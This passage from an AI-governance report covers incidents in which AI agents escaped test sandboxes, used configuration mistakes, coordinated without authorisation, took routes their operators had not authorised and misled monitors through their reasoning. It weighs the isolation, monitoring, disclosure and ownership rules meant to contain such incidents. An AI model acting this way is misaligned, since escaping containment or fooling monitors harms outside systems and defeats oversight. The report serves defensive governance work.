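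The plan for decision rights was less advanced. OpenAI promised a framework of severity triggers, including attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and circumvention of another company's security. Under those triggers, staff would have had to escalate the message board they saw in late May even if everyone considered it ordinary reward hacking. OpenAI also promised to clarify who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify affected parties and approve a restart. It listed all this under the heading "Changes made" but described most of it in the future tense, and it didn't say which role would hold each right.

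OpenAI now requires high-risk work to run inside virtual machines with two separate layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster. It also removed the package store from these research environments and added controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own network boundary. The two layers of isolation depend on each other much less than the old boundary and the package store did. But both rely on someone correctly identifying the work as high-risk or untrusted, so that classification needs an owner too.

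The monitoring was in use by late October. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated stages, from probes of a model's internal activity to an automated investigation, followed by a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing the monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A pause rule can't stop activity the monitor misses, so the network controls have to work without it.

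Progress on restarts is harder to judge. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Whoever approves a restart would then have specific documentation to examine. But OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still writing the framework.

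Disclosure has improved in one respect. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, also from September, set out a process for investigating and publishing such behaviour, and reported on six examples from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. Such a process might have brought together what different teams knew in May and June. But the public framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can change it when disclosure becomes inconvenient.

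### What Anthropic asked of itself and its partners

Anthropic's rules for outside testers cover most of the assumptions that failed in its own incidents. By default, a test sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the access keys for that service must stay outside the sandbox. Testers should verify this configuration before every evaluation and also confirm that the task can be solved.

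The prompt has to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries as instructions. During the run, a monitor given the scope should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. Anthropic's replays showed that a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor, so the network traffic is the most important of these inputs.

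Before a run, partners do an escape test without internet access and under close human supervision. The test is useful, but it puts a lot of trust in the partner, who builds the environment, tests it and reports that it is safe. Anthropic's published rules don't require anyone at Anthropic to see the result before the run starts. A second sign-off, from Anthropic, would take little time and would help most when the partner is rushing to finish before a model's release.

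By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed outside cyber evaluations under these practices, which it says it also follows internally. It was also running its own real-time classifier on internal cyber tests. Anthropic searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox tooling. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

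Those findings support checking before every evaluation, since configuration mistakes weren't confined to one supplier. The findings don't show that the new checks work, because the transcripts came from earlier runs. Better evidence would be the number of runs delayed because they failed a check, and the number of planted mistakes the checks have caught. If no run failed a check for a year, that would be a reason to test the checks.

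### Where one company's duty ends

Most AI agents depend on several organisations, each of which controls only part of the stack.

| Organisation | What it can reasonably guarantee | What it has to leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which of its safeguards are on, and what it has told the model | The state of a partner's network |
| Evaluator | The test machines, their connections and the targets | How the model behaves if a connection is open |
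| Software supplier | Fixes for flaws it knows about | Installing the fixes, and unusual uses of the software |
| Cloud host | Separation between its customers | Whether a customer's application requires a login |
| Deployer | Which data and tools the agent can use, and who approves its actions | Monitoring inside the developer's own systems |

In July, Modal's part of this arrangement apparently worked. Modal confirmed that its platform and the isolation between customers weren't compromised, and the customer was responsible for the missing login on the application that agents took over. Modal's guarantee could hold even while its service was used to attack someone else.

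Responsibility for the package store was divided differently because OpenAI ran its own copy of JFrog's software. JFrog had to fix the flaws, while OpenAI had to install the fixes and decide whether a package store belonged inside a security boundary at all. Only OpenAI could decide to remove the store from its research environments. It also helped JFrog reproduce the flaws and check the patches.

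Cloud companies often publish shared-responsibility models that divide security duties between themselves and their customers. Microsoft's version for AI distinguishes the platform that runs a model, the application built on it, and how people use that application. Microsoft takes on more of these duties when it sells a finished assistant than when a customer runs its own model on rented machines. This division is a good starting point for an ownership table, but it covers whole areas of work, and a gap usually concerns something much smaller, such as whether one approved service can relay traffic.

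OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes how OpenAI can monitor customers' agents and sometimes stop them. The coverage depends on how the customer's software sends its requests. OpenAI monitors requests sent through the newer Responses API and can automatically stop those that use certain methods of preserving the conversation. For other Responses API requests, it can only send an alert. The system doesn't cover requests sent through the Chat Completions API, though other safety checks apply. Two customers using the same model could therefore have different safety stacks.

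The guide also warns that setting up a channel to receive alerts doesn't turn on automatic stopping, and that an alert marked "paused" means only that OpenAI registered a block. The agent may still be running, and OpenAI can't undo what the agent has already done. The customer has to check its own records to find out what happened.

OpenAI's guide is one of the clearest published statements of an interface in an AI stack. Its weakness is that customers don't have to accept it, and can connect an agent to OpenAI's service without anyone having read it. Under the railway rule, a hazard would stay open until the receiving company replied. A company deploying an agent should enter each warning in its own register and name the person who will receive the alerts.

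An intrusion at Anthropic in October shows that the same problem extends beyond models and test sandboxes. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. The intrusion did not expose model weights, source code or conversations.

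Anthropic's security work in the spring had reduced the number of accounts with access to model weights or customer data, which may have helped limit the damage. But a business tool can still hold sensitive information and provide a way in. Anthropic said Cathedral had broken the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Anyone sending agents against another company's systems needs to agree the scope with that company beforehand, and the published bounty programme evidently didn't settle the scope here.

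### What the state laws reach

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law will require large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The Illinois law is similar but adds annual independent audits from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first among the states.

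These laws cover interfaces between companies only indirectly, because their main duties fall on the developer. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but that doesn't require a test supplier to confirm that its network is closed. The law also defines critical safety incidents largely in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. A developer may therefore not have to report a break-in that injures nobody, even if the break-in reveals a gap that could later cause much worse harm.

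OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with SB 53, shows how general such documents can be. It makes one legal entity answerable for compliance in the United States and another in the EU, so a regulator can learn which company to hold responsible. It refers readers to a separate document for more on deployment decisions. An engineer can't use the framework to find out who owns the network boundary of a test sandbox.

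The Illinois audits could go further if auditors ask for evidence from both sides of an interface. For an outside evaluation, this would be the developer's statement of what it assumed and the partner's record of the check. An auditor who examines only the developer's policies could miss the same misunderstanding that Anthropic and Irregular missed.

Some lawmakers want to go beyond current law. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that legislators from California, New York and Illinois asked the leading companies in September for an industry-wide safety agreement. Representative Lieu's office describes a proposed Kill Switch Act in Congress that would let federal authorities halt AI models, and a separate bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful ones. The power to halt a model could help in an emergency, but someone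 inside the company would still have to notice the emergency and report it in time.

### METR's call for independent investigations

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, METR proposed that AI companies systematically record such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them. As The Decoder describes the proposal, an investigation should establish how the model behaved, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause.

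This requires much more access than METR and Redwood later received. Investigators would be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, researchers would also remove parts of the training data to see how the model changed. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

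*If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* points out that a harmful action doesn't prove a model is misaligned, because the model may have had a benign reason for it. This is a good scientific reason to investigate such actions thoroughly. Anthropic's account of its own incidents changed considerably after it replayed them.

One objection is that studying a model's motives draws attention away from the people who set up the test. Mitchell, an expert quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, worries that talk of AI "going rogue" obscures human decisions: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, also quoted there, answers that agents from several developers repeatedly chose routes their operators hadn't authorised. Both are right about part of the problem. METR's questions are well suited to explaining the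 model's behaviour, but an investigation also needs to establish who knew about each warning, who could have stopped the run and who approved the restart.

Another objection is that voluntary investigations depend on the company's consent. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams note that, as far as they know, only people with OpenAI's permission have examined the Hugging Face incident. They propose a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with specialists such as METR. This would be much stronger than a voluntary system, because the company under investigation couldn't choose the dates or the questions. But the body would take time to create, and voluntary investigations can begin now.

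Deep access brings its own security risk, because the developer would rely on the security of any investigator holding its unreleased models or training data. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. Running the analysis on the developer's premises reduces this risk but gives the developer more control, so the developer and the investigator need to agree on terms before an incident.

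The capacity to investigate may be the most practical limit. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents across the major developers, and even the limited investigation at OpenAI depended heavily on AI to read the evidence. Companies can't investigate every incident at that depth. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra says that securing test environments alone is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will become better at finding holes. If Cotra is right, investigators should prioritize incidents that reveal something new about motives or shared safeguards, even when the damage was small.

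### An ownership table for an outside evaluation

The table below is a template for a hacking test that an outside partner runs with the developer's classifiers switched off. Each role should have a named person and a deputy before the test. The developer's evaluation lead acts as integrator, but the safeguards lead has to approve switching off the classifiers, and either company can refuse to start.

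| Assumption or decision | Owner | Who must agree | Evidence required | If it is missing or fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sandbox connects only to the model's service | Partner's infrastructure lead | Developer's evaluation lead | Failed attempts to reach outside addresses, directly and through every approved service, just before the run | Don't start |
| Targets belong to the exercise | Partner's exercise designer | Developer's evaluation lead | A check of every name and address against real ones | Change the target |
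| The model can finish or give up | Partner's exercise designer | Developer's evaluation lead | A working solution and a tested command for ending the task | Remove the task |
| The prompt states the scope as instructions | Developer's evaluation lead | Partner's exercise designer | The final prompt, approved by both | Rewrite it |
| Classifiers may be off | Developer's safeguards lead | Partner's infrastructure lead | A tested replacement and an expiry date | Keep them on |
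| The monitor detects activity outside the scope | Developer's monitoring lead | Partner's security lead | A harmless planted violation that triggers an alert and ends a trial run | Don't start |
| Alerts reach people who can act | Security leads at both companies | Both evaluation teams | A practice page answered by both on-call responders | Don't start |
| Stop the run | Either on-call responder, or the monitor | Nobody | An alert not shown to be false within the agreed limit | Cut the connection, then preserve the machines and logs |
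| Restart the run | Developer's evaluation lead | Partner's infrastructure lead and the safeguards lead | A new containment test and an answer to every open warning | Stay paused |
| Tell affected outsiders | Developer's security lead | Nobody | Signs that an agent used an outside system | Notify its owner by the agreed deadline, while the partner warns its other customers |
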